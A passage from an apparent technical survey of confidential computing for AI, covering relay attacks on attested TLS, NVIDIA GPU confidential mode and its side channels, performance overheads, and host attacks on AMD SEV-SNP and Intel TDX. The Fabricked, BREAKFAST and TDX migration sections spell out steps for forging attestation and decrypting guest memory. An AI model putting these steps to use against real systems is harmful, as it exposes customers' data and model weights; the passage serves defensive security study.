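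| Challenge and early exporter | None listed | To forward both |
| Challenge and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, Meta's updated design, a Confidential Computing Consortium project | The matching private key |
| Challenge, public key and early exporter | Version 6 of a draft standard | The matching private key |

The early exporter adds little here because, without a key from an earlier connection, anyone who sees the client's first message can calculate it.

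The researchers defined three levels of binding, which tie the report to the shared secret, to the keys that encrypt the handshake, or to the keys that encrypt the application's data. Each level implies the weaker ones. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to a standards mailing list, reports that none of the tested designs achieved even the weakest level. The group's own repair reaches the middle level. The group believes that attestation during the handshake cannot reach the strongest level without breaking other properties of TLS, because the machine has to send its report before the keys for application data exist.

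Meta's design was part of Private Processing, the company's system for AI features in WhatsApp. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed the design thoroughly without finding the relay attack, but had not used formal methods such as ProVerif. In the Sardar group's model of the earlier version, an attacker would not have needed to steal a key.

#### How serious the flaw is

In most of the affected systems, the binding includes the server's public key, so an attacker must first obtain the matching private key. CVE-2026-33697, which covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* notes that getting the key requires physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack. *TEE Anchor* argues that, under its assumptions, a well-designed binding fails only after a physical attack.

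Sardar and colleagues make a reasonable case against this. Software in the guest normally creates the key, and the report does not show how. An operator might supply the key from outside, a programming error might leak it, or two copies of a virtual machine might generate the same one. They also cite a 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while signalling success. None of these requires anyone to open the server's case, but something else has to go wrong first.

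Their comparison with other attacks is less convincing. They conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing because the severity score of 7.5 is higher than those of several well-known attacks on the hardware. Two of the physical attacks on their list have no score, and severity scores depend heavily on whether an attack works over a network, so a low or missing score does not mean that an attack does little damage.

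In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI acknowledged the limitation and set out a plan to address it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable project in July 2026, and in September the company Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. According to Sardar and colleagues, Meta's system and Contrast were both still vulnerable that month.

#### Whether the fault lies in attestation or in the protocol

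SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presented the finding as a problem for confidential computing as a whole. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects that the hardware still isolates guests and signs accurate reports, and that the flaw is in how certain protocols attach a report to a connection. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but his description is right, because the relay doesn't forge a report or read protected memory.

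Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first, giving it a secret if it passes, and basing the connection on that secret. This still requires a binding, because whoever releases the secret has to encrypt it for a key named in the report, and an attacker who has stolen that key will receive the secret too.

There is sharper disagreement over whether attestation during the handshake can be repaired. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) propose a binding derived from the first two handshake messages and the server's public key. Those messages contain fresh values from both sides, so if an attacker substitutes its own, the genuine machine's report no longer matches the client's connection. If the attacker forwards them unchanged, the report matches, but the attacker cannot calculate the encryption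 keys.

Sardar and colleagues reply that this binding contains no shared secret and so doesn't prevent relays. The binding isn't among the seven in their published table, so those results don't settle whether it prevents them. Sheffer and colleagues' argument looks sound if the TEE creates the TLS key, never releases it, and checks what it signs. Sheffer and colleagues concede that when the TLS software runs outside the TEE, a hostile host could conduct the handshake itself and request a matching report from the TEE, which would work unless the TEE rejects the request. The two sides differ mainly over how far a standard may rely on those conditions.

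Sardar favours attestation after the handshake and is a co-author of a rival draft that uses it. Once the handshake is complete, the client and server can each calculate an "exporter", a value derived from the connection's secrets. In a relay, the client-to-attacker and attacker-to-server connections have different exporters. The genuine server puts its exporter in the report, and the client detects that it differs from the client's own. The client must send nothing confidential until this check succeeds. Sardar says that Google and Microsoft already use attestation after the handshake.

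This may require changes to applications. Gu and colleagues avoid these changes with TLSLatch, which attests that the server's fresh public value came from inside the confidential virtual machine and holds back outgoing traffic until the check is complete. Existing programs, certificates and TLS libraries do not need to change.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS standard, has a working group on the problem. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a protocol that binds reports to a TLS 1.3 connection without changing TLS's existing messages or the way it derives keys. These limits still allow attestation during the handshake, but they rule out some of the deeper repairs to it. The charter also commits the group to work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification. By late September 2026, the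 group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases. Both rival protocols were still individual proposals, so companies that deploy attested TLS had no agreed standard to follow.

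## Confidential computing on AI accelerators

A confidential virtual machine protects the memory attached to the CPU, but large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. TDX and SEV-SNP treat a GPU as an untrusted device. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to extend that protection to the GPU. NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper-generation H100 and has kept it in the newer Blackwell generation.

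### Why the GPU needs readable weights

A GPU generates text by multiplying a model's weights by numbers derived from the prompt, and its arithmetic units cannot do this with ordinary ciphertext. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data but can be up to 10,000 times slower (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). The GPU therefore has to decrypt the weights before using them.

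The H100 protects the weights in its memory with access controls rather than encryption. An accelerator could in principle keep weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them on each read, as the CPU does for a confidential virtual machine. But the H100's memory chips are inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't simply fit an interposer between them. Opening the package to probe the connections would probably ruin the chip, and NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model.

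Leaving the weights in the CPU's encrypted memory until the GPU needs them would be far too slow. On NVIDIA's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB per second over the encrypted link from the CPU. A model that uses all 140 GB of its weights for each new word would need

140 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 14 seconds per word.

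### From the virtual machine to the H100

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how the confidential mode works from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source drivers and their own experiments. Suppose a model's owner has sent an encrypted weight file to a confidential virtual machine with one H100.

1. The server's administrator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. A small processor on the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor, starts after code in read-only memory has checked NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks the signature too.
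2. NVIDIA's driver in the guest supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks the first part of this firmware, which then loads and checks the rest. Another processor, SEC2, starts after the GSP and handles signed or encrypted commands.
3. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
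4. The guest checks the GPU's attestation report and marks the GPU as ready to run programs.
5. The guest decrypts the weight file in its private memory. NVIDIA's software encrypts the weights again, piece by piece, and places them in a staging buffer in shared memory.
6. A copy engine, one of the GPU's DMA units, fetches each piece, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the "compute protected region". This region takes up most of the GPU's memory.
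7. The GPU's compute units read the weights there. The hardware blocks them from accessing memory outside the region, and a copy engine encrypts any results before they leave.

An H100 uses six keys for traffic with the GSP and six for SEC2. Each of its eight copy engines has separate keys for the two directions of travel and for user and kernel software, which gives

6 + 6 + (8 × 2 × 2) = 44 keys.

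The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the key with a 96-bit number that changes for every message and adds a tag that reveals tampering. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the sender and receiver each keep a count of messages. If the host replays message 7 when the GPU expects message 8, the tag doesn't match and the GPU rejects it. Data in transit to the GPU therefore has the freshness guarantee that TDX and SEV-SNP lack for main memory.

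On an ordinary server, the host can read the GPU's memory and its control registers directly over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and its devices. Confidential mode blocks this access to the protected region of memory and to most of the registers. It also limits the baseboard management controller (BMC) to basic information about the card's health, and disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters. Resetting the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the next customer can use it.

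None of this helps if an attacker gets into the guest, because the guest has the keys and the original data. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can open a command prompt inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system releases secrets only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it turns off memory dumps in the guest's kernel.

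### How the GPU proves what it is

The guest needs evidence that it is sharing keys with a genuine GPU in confidential mode. GPU attestation works much like CPU attestation, but NVIDIA supplies the certificates and reference values.

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither software nor the host can read this key. Each time the GPU starts, it creates an attestation key from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, and it signs a certificate for that key with the device identity key.

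Certificates for the device, the provisioning service and the GPU model link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies part of this chain and could have been tampered with, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also checks with an NVIDIA server that none of the certificates has been revoked.

The GPU then signs a report that contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of its driver and boot firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of acceptable measurements for those versions. If any measurement does not match, the GPU fails attestation.

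As with a CPU's report, a match doesn't mean the firmware is free of flaws. Most of the firmware is closed, and outsiders cannot be sure which processor produces the report. NVIDIA attributed this job to the Foundation Security Processor in a talk, but to SEC2 in its patents.

The security company CENSUS tested Intel TDX with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. Its paper *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) concludes that outsiders cannot independently verify some of the firmware on which the chain of trust depends. The GPU's attestation report also doesn't show whether the guest has marked the GPU as ready.

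A remote client must also verify that the CPU and GPU attestation reports come from the same machine. TEE.fail, which describes a physical attack on memory, shows that an attacker can reuse another machine's GPU attestation.

### What the host could still see

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented their study at the MLSys 2026 conference. They tested a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, but gave their SEV-SNP guests only one GPU because the server's software did not support more. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record traffic and replaced an encryption library with a version that logged its use.

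To find out which control registers stayed open, they read a 16 MB range of addresses from the host, 4 bytes at a time:

2^24 ÷ 2^2 = 2^22, or about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

This is a large reduction, but what the open fields do matters more than how many there are, and NVIDIA has not published a full description of them. A zero could mean that the GPU hides a register or that no register exists at that address. The scan tested only reads, so it does not show which registers the host can write to.

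The team then examined six kinds of communication between the guest and the GPU.

| Communication | What NVIDIA protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Message headers, queue positions and memory addresses |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing that can reveal the size |
| Reports of memory faults | Details of the fault | A pointer that shows when a fault occurs |
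| Moving data between CPU and GPU memory automatically | The data and most commands | SEC2's command queue and completion signals |
| Erasing freed memory | Commands against alteration, but not against reading | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Not established | Not established |

The exposed queue positions are the most serious finding. By changing them, a host might make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder commands, though it couldn't read or forge the commands themselves. The host could also point SEC2's queue to its own commands, but SEC2 would reject any without a valid signature. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it sends completion signals unprotected, and the host could falsify them. The researchers identified these as possible attacks but did not use them to corrupt a running model.

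The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers for the timing test. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar times, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The researchers recommended hiding such differences and encrypting the exposed command data, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

#### What this reveals about a model

A host could use the exposed data to learn when the GPU is busy, when it frees memory and sometimes what kind of command it has received. Encryption also does not hide how much data passes through the staging buffer, so the host could probably estimate a model's size as the model loads. With enough observations, the host might recognise a familiar model or distinguish long prompts from short ones, although the study did not test this.

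None of the leaks exposes the weights, prompts or answers themselves. Earlier researchers reconstructed models by observing unencrypted traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. The same method would be much harder against an H100 in confidential mode.

The study's evidence is weakest for model weights and prompts, the most valuable data, because they travel through CUDA, whose main components are closed-source. The team saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' keys and call encryption functions, which is consistent with NVIDIA's description, but could not follow the data all the way to the GPU. Readers must therefore still rely largely on NVIDIA's claims that this data is protected.

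### From Hopper to Blackwell

A single H100 has 80 GB of memory, too little for many large models, so operators split these models across several GPUs. NVLink connects the GPUs directly, and switches route data between them.

On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe. It works only on certain air-cooled servers, and one virtual machine has to take all eight GPUs and all four switches. The mode encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs, because NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. NVIDIA also added the switches' configuration to the attestation process. No other customer uses the NVLink connections at the same time, so the main risk is someone with physical access who can tap them or tamper with a switch.

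On Blackwell, NVLink encrypts traffic between GPUs in hardware, and one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran models this way on eight B200s.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the Blackwell B100 does, although they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid also describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but they took the security guarantees as given and measured only performance. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes encrypted NVLink and a new way to connect to the CPU, but does not say that Blackwell encrypts the memory in its package. Without confirmation from NVIDIA, customers shouldn't assume it does.

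| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in Protected PCIe mode | Up to eight |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Link to the CPU | Encrypted data through staging buffers | The same, with direct access planned |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted | Unconfirmed |

TDX Connect or SEV-TIO would replace the staging buffer with direct access over an encrypted PCIe link. The CPU, GPU, firmware and drivers must all support this, and it was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026. Once a guest admits a GPU in this way, the GPU becomes part of the guest's trusted computing base (TCB), and a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose the guest's memory as well as the model.

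NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the next generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack with the Vera Rubin NVL72. On current systems, confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfer from a GPU to a network card, so data sent between GPUs in different servers has to pass through both servers' CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second for confidential servers, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones.

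### How much it slows a model down

Asad and Grunseid provide the most detailed measurements for Blackwell. They ran the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. Most of these tests used SGLang, a program for serving language models.

| Model and size | B200s | Conditions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
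| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1 | SGLang patched for confidential mode | Under 1% in the main test |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 1 | Standard SGLang, with overlapping of work off in both modes | 1.7–2.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 4 | Patched, long answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | Patched, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 8 | Patched, short answers | 11% with 4,000-token prompts, 2% with 32,000 |

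Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model processes. The 8-billion-parameter model lost the most performance, mainly because nobody had adapted its software to confidential mode rather than because of its size. Even the patched 72-billion-parameter model lost 6.5% in its worst test, which used long prompts and fairly long answers.

#### Where the time goes

One cost comes from sending commands to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. A test with vLLM, another serving program, involved about 185 submissions for each round of new tokens, so the extra time was

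185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per round.

An ordinary round took 4.5 milliseconds, so the added time cut throughput by about a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The added time per round stays roughly the same when a server handles more users at once, so it is less noticeable on a busy server. Software can also record a sequence of commands as a "CUDA graph" and submit them all together. In an artificial test that put a whole round into one graph, confidential computing made the round take 4% longer, compared with 141% longer without the graph.

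SGLang has a different problem. After each round, it copies the new tokens back to the CPU, normally while the GPU works on the next round, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced GPU utilisation from 74% to 57% in the busiest test. The patch moves the copying to a separate thread so the two jobs can overlap again, but Asad and Grunseid report that serving programs did not yet include it as standard.

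Encrypting NVLink traffic also slows models that run on several GPUs. Bandwidth for direct transfers fell by about 11 to 18%, and the latency of a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Much of this traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the performance loss is greatest when the answer is short. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14.4% with 256-token answers but only about 3% with 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss for long answers and kept 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. Dividing the model differently can reduce the traffic, but encryption still slows what remains.

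The slow link to the CPU matters mainly at start-up. Asad and Grunseid measured speeds of 3.5 to 10 GB per second in different tests, so 140 GB of weights would take 14 to 40 seconds to load, compared with about 3 seconds in ordinary mode. Training involves much more communication between GPUs, and two 16-bit training tests on eight GPUs took 11% and 13% longer. Confidential mode did not slow the GPU's calculations, and it reserved only 700 MB of the B200's 183 GB of memory.

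#### How far to trust the low figures

NVIDIA (2026) reports similar results for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its B300, with losses of 1.0 to 7.5% depending on load and prompt length. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid are from the company Confidential.ai, so both probably benefit from low reported losses. But Asad and Grunseid's account is more convincing because they also published the large losses and explained how to reproduce them.

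Independent measurements of performance loss for small models vary widely. Chrapek and colleagues found losses of 4 to 8% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an H100. Schambach and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on an H200, another Hopper GPU, and found losses of 62.8% with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64. The H200 test used 8-bit weights and short prompts, so each round probably finished quickly and the fixed overhead took up a larger share of the time. Customers should therefore test their own model and software before relying on a loss of 1 to 3%.

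### Other accelerators

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs were the only accelerators of this kind in large-scale use when Chrapek and colleagues published their 2025 study. Researchers have designed similar protection for Graphcore's AI processors (IPUs) and for the neural processing units (NPUs) in some other chips. AMD's SEV-TIO is a CPU feature and doesn't protect an accelerator's own memory.

Small models can also run entirely on the CPU inside TDX or SGX. For Llama 2 models on one processor, Chrapek and colleagues generally found throughput losses of about 10% or less. When there were few requests, renting a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as using the CPU, but the CPU lost this advantage at a batch size of 128. Unlike the H100, the CPU also encrypts the memory that holds the weights, but this memory is on separate modules that an attacker can reach with an interposer.

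## Attacks on confidential virtual machines by a malicious host

SEV-SNP and TDX are supposed to protect a guest even when the host operator controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed both using software alone. These attacks matter most to customers who pay for confidential computing because they don't trust the host or worry that an intruder has taken it over.

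### Fabricked

An EPYC server processor consists of several small chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric. One part of this network, the Data Fabric, sends each memory request to its destination. Some physical addresses refer to main memory, while others refer to the control registers of devices, an arrangement called memory-mapped I/O (MMIO). The Data Fabric has separate routing rules for memory and for devices, and firmware must set them each time the machine starts.

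*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), a paper from ETH Zurich, identifies which components set these rules. AMD's security processor (PSP) sets the rules for main memory and locks them before the main cores start. The UEFI boot firmware then sets the rules for devices, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. The firmware should then ask the PSP to lock those rules as well. SEV-SNP treats the UEFI firmware as hostile, yet the PSP never checked that the firmware had made this request.

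An unlocked device rule can affect access to main memory as well as devices. If it affected only devices, it would be harmless, since SEV-SNP keeps nothing critical in their registers. The researchers found that when a main core requests main memory, the Data Fabric follows the memory rules, but when the PSP does, the Data Fabric checks the device rules first. A device rule that overlaps main memory therefore diverts the PSP's requests but not the cores'.

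The attack uses this to corrupt the reverse map table, which records the owner of each memory page:

1. The server starts with altered UEFI firmware that leaves the device rules unlocked.
2. The hypervisor adds a device rule that covers the table's memory and leads nowhere.
3. The hypervisor asks the PSP to initialise SEV-SNP. The PSP writes the table's secure starting values, the Data Fabric discards them, and the PSP reports success.
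4. The table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand. Some of its entries are supposed to protect the table itself, so by setting those to allow writing, the hypervisor can change any page's owner later.

Fabricked uses this control to read and write the memory of a guest that has already passed attestation. SEV-SNP has a debugging mode in which the PSP decrypts a guest's memory for the hypervisor. The attestation report would normally reveal that this mode is on, but the attack turns it on after the customer has checked the report.

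The PSP stores the debug setting in an encrypted page of information about the guest, and only the reverse map table stops the hypervisor from overwriting that page. The hypervisor doesn't have the encryption key, so it can't choose what an altered block will decrypt to. But the debug setting is a single bit, so each random change has a 1 in 2 chance of turning it on, and the expected number of attempts is

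1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

The researchers needed 1.97 attempts on average over 1,006 trials. The mean time was 1.59 milliseconds, including the failed attempts, which the guest cannot detect.

The same page contains the guest's launch measurement. The researchers started an honest guest, saved its encrypted measurement, and later replaced a malicious guest's measurement with it. In every attempt, the PSP then signed a report that listed the honest measurement. A model's owner who relied on such a report would release the decryption key for the weights to a program chosen by the host.

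#### Affected processors and repair

Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for older ones. AMD's bulletin for this flaw (CVE-2025-54510), *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), also mentions only "some Zen 5-based products" in its summary, but its table lists fixes for every EPYC generation with SEV-SNP, back to the 7003 series. Older processors may therefore also be vulnerable.

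AMD attributes the flaw to a missing lock check in the PSP's firmware. The researchers recommend that the PSP check or set the lock itself and then rebuild its map of memory, because hostile firmware could have added an overlapping rule before the lock took effect. They could not determine whether the odd routing order is a hardware fault or intentional, but in either case the attack should fail if the lock is on and the map is accurate.

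Some motherboards run only firmware that their maker has signed, which would make it harder for an intruder to install the altered UEFI firmware. This protection is little help against a cloud company that designs its own boards, and SEV-SNP doesn't check whether a board has it.

AMD scored the flaw at 5.9 out of 10 and recorded no effect on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that can decrypt all of a guest's memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe the flaw as a threat to both confidentiality and integrity.

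### RMPocalypse and BREAKFAST

*RMPocalypse*, published in October 2025, attacks the same table at the same moment. The table can't protect itself until the PSP has filled it in. AMD's design was supposed to stop the main cores from writing to the table during this interval, but a hypervisor still could, and one corrupted entry was enough to undo the protection.

The attacker could then turn on debugging, forge reports, insert code into a guest or restore old register contents. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could extract all of a guest's secrets with a 100% success rate. AMD calls the flaw (CVE-2025-0033) a race condition and scores it 5.9, the same as Fabricked. A firmware update fixes it. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a server manufacturer's notice, lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected.

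RMPocalypse let the hypervisor write to the table when AMD meant to block those writes. Fabricked stopped the PSP's writes from reaching the table, so blocking the hypervisor's writes more carefully would not have prevented it.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another way to misuse the interconnect on Zen 4 and Zen 5. The PSP has the highest privilege on the chip and can write to internal control registers that the hypervisor cannot write to. But the hypervisor can move the addresses of some internal components so that they overlap the memory of a guest it controls. It then requests a routine PSP operation on that guest's memory, and the PSP's write goes to the control registers instead. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a trusted component uses its own privileges on an attacker's behalf.

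Giersfeld and colleagues used the technique to turn off the IOMMU's SEV-SNP checks, which let host-controlled devices access gu
memory. They could then forge attestation and enable debugging in 1 to 25 milliseconds, with complete reliability. AMD (2026) published two identifiers for the flaws in May and announced boot firmware updates. It scored the more severe flaw at 8.5 because an attacker might also use it to run code on the PSP.

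Fabricked and BREAKFAST both exploit the hypervisor's ability to reconfigure the interconnect. Giersfeld and colleagues regard them as examples of a wider class of attacks and call fixes for the individual flaws a stop-gap. More such attacks seem likely unless AMD restricts what untrusted software can change in the interconnect.

### StackWarp and CacheWarp

A host can also harm a guest without reading or overwriting its encrypted memory. Programs use an area of memory called the stack to store temporary data and return addresses, which determine where the program continues when a function ends. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. AMD cores contain a "stack engine" that tracks changes to this pointer so that later instructions don't have to wait for each change to finish.

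*StackWarp*, disclosed in January 2026, interferes with that engine through an undocumented control bit that changes how it works. The hypervisor can set this bit because of inadequate access controls, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. The attack depends on simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads at once. If the guest occupies one thread and the attacker the other, the attacker can shift the guest's stack pointer by a predictable amount. The guest may then read the wrong data or return to the wrong place in a program.

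CISPA, the German research centre where the discoverers work, reports successful attacks on RSA keys, the remote login program OpenSSH, and sudo, which grants administrator rights on Linux. The attacker never needs to see decrypted memory. SEV-SNP protected the guest's memory and saved registers, but it did not protect a setting that affected both threads of a core.

The flaw (CVE-2025-29943) affects Zen 1 to Zen 5, and AMD gave it a severity score of 4.6, according to The Hacker News (2026). AMD told SecurityWeek that patches for EPYC processors had been available since July 2025. They include microcode that an operator can load without restarting the server. Turning off SMT should also prevent the attacker from running code alongside the guest on the same core, though this reduces performance. A guest's owner can forbid SMT in the launch policy, which appears in the attestation report.

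The earlier CacheWarp attack (CVE-2023-20592) also altered a guest's behaviour. It used the INVD instruction, which empties a processor's cache without first saving changed data to memory. A guest that had just updated a value could then read the old one, which is dangerous if, for example, the value records whether a password was correct. In November 2023 AMD released microcode to stop the attack on third-generation EPYC processors. Older generations remained exposed, but AMD had never promised that their versions of SEV would protect integrity.

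### Flaws in the TDX module

Outside reviewers have examined the TDX module three times, with Intel's help. Aktas and colleagues reviewed the first version before Intel released it. Google Project Zero (2023) announced 10 confirmed vulnerabilities from that review. SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX* adds that the review took nine months and that Intel fixed nine of the flaws in code and addressed the tenth by changing its written guidance.

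Microsoft then spent four months reviewing version 1.5. Intel's report on this joint review lists three new features that received particular attention, including live migration, which moves a running guest to another server. Swidowski and colleagues reviewed the same version for Google in 2025. This time they had a working TDX server for testing attacks and used Google's Gemini model to help analyse the code.

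| Review | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Version 1.0, before release | 81 possible attack vectors, 10 vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft and Intel | Version 1.5 | 29 attack vectors, six findings |
| Google, February 2026 | Version 1.5, in production | Five vulnerabilities and several lesser weaknesses |

The falling totals don't show that TDX became safer, because the reviews had different scopes and the most serious flaw of 2026 was in software customers were already using. That flaw was in live migration, one of the features Microsoft had examined.

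#### The migration flaw

During a migration, the TDX module on the old server encrypts the guest's memory and settings, and the module on the new server decrypts them. The hypervisors carry only the encrypted data. The new server's module imports the guest's fixed settings in several parts and may pause between them so that the hypervisor can handle interrupts.

The module checked each setting as it arrived and refused any migratable guest that had debugging turned on. While the import was paused, however, a hostile hypervisor could overwrite the settings and turn debugging on by calling the function for setting up a new guest. The module then resumed the import without rechecking the settings. Intel assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-30513 and scored it at 8.4 in advisory INTEL-SA-01397 (Intel, 2026).

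Debugging gives the hypervisor access to the guest's private memory and to the key that protects the migration data, so the hypervisor can decrypt everything it receives from the old server. Swidowski and colleagues also describe an attack that needs only one server, in which the host begins a migration to itself, never completes it, and keeps reading the guest's memory while the guest runs. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* points out that a host could do this after attestation, when the customer has already sent its secrets.

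The attack works only if the guest's owner has allowed migration. Intel fixed this by adding a separate "import started" state in which the module rejects calls to the ordinary setup function.

The other four vulnerabilities let a malicious hypervisor or guest read parts of the TDX module's memory. One exposed up to 8 KB of data beyond the end of a buffer, and the other three depended on speculative execution. The leaked data could include random values that the module uses to make attacks on its code harder, so these flaws would be most useful to an attacker who combined them with another vulnerability. Google scored them between 4.1 and 4.4.

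The 34,862 lines that Intel added after version 1.0 support live migration and virtual machines inside a guest. Of these lines, 8,034 only define data fields, processor settings and tables of states. Customers depend on all this code even if they never migrate a guest. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the five flaws against its customers.

#### Fixes in February and August 2026

The fixes for the five flaws are in TDX module versions 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Those versions were out of date within six months. In August, Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in advisory INTEL-SA-01436, which affect versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16. Two could expose data, and the most serious, an authentication failure, has a score of 7.0. Intel employees found all three.

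On the same day, Intel disclosed flaws in the components that defend TDX against hostile boot firmware. Advisory INTEL-SA-01439 (Intel, 2026) describes a flaw in the Alias Checking Trusted Module, which looks for separate addresses that lead to the same memory. An attacker who controls the start-up code and System Management Mode (SMM) could exploit the flaw, which Intel scores at 8.5. Advisory INTEL-SA-01379 (Intel, 2026) reports that some Xeon 6 processors mishandled overlaps between protected memory ranges, which an attacker in SMM could use to gain privileges. Advisory INTEL-SA-01442 (Intel, 2026) describes two less severe firmware flaws.

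These advisories are weaker evidence than Fabricked because none describes a demonstrated attack, but they show that Intel's defences against hostile firmware have also had serious flaws. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test whether Fabricked had an equivalent on Intel but could not, because Intel doesn't document its memory routing or the program that checks it. The lack of a published attack on TDX's memory routing may therefore be due more to the difficulty of studying it than to its security.

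### Side channels that remain by design

Manufacturers have issued fixes for the flaws above, but they do not promise to stop a host from learning secrets by watching how a guest behaves.

#### Single-stepping

A hypervisor can set a timer to interrupt a guest after each machine instruction and then observe the effects of each one separately, such as which page of memory the guest used. If a program takes different steps for a 0 and a 1 in a secret key, the host can work out the key bit by bit. In a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, Wilke showed that this works on SEV-SNP and published software for it.

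Intel's TDX module has a countermeasure that looks for suspiciously frequent interruptions and, when it detects them, switches to a mode meant to prevent single-stepping. *TDXdown*, published in October 2024, found flaws in both the detection and the prevention mode. Intel replied in its own *TDXDown* (2024) that the countermeasure was an extra layer of defence, and that an attacker would still need a weakness in the guest's cryptographic software. Intel improved the countermeasure in module version 1.5.06, which stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time.

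*TDXploit* then exploited the improved countermeasure to single-step a victim with over 99.99% accuracy, better than without the countermeasure. The researchers ran their own guest to work out the countermeasure's internal state, which let them predict and control when it would act. They used this single-stepping to attack ECDSA signatures in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

Each step took 3.7 milliseconds. A core can execute around 3 billion instructions in a second, so following one second of ordinary work would take

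3 × 10^9 × 0.0037 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

Single-stepping is therefore practical against a short cryptographic routine but not against a large model's entire computation. For an AI service, the greater risk is exposure of the keys that decrypt its weights and protect its connections.

#### Memory access patterns

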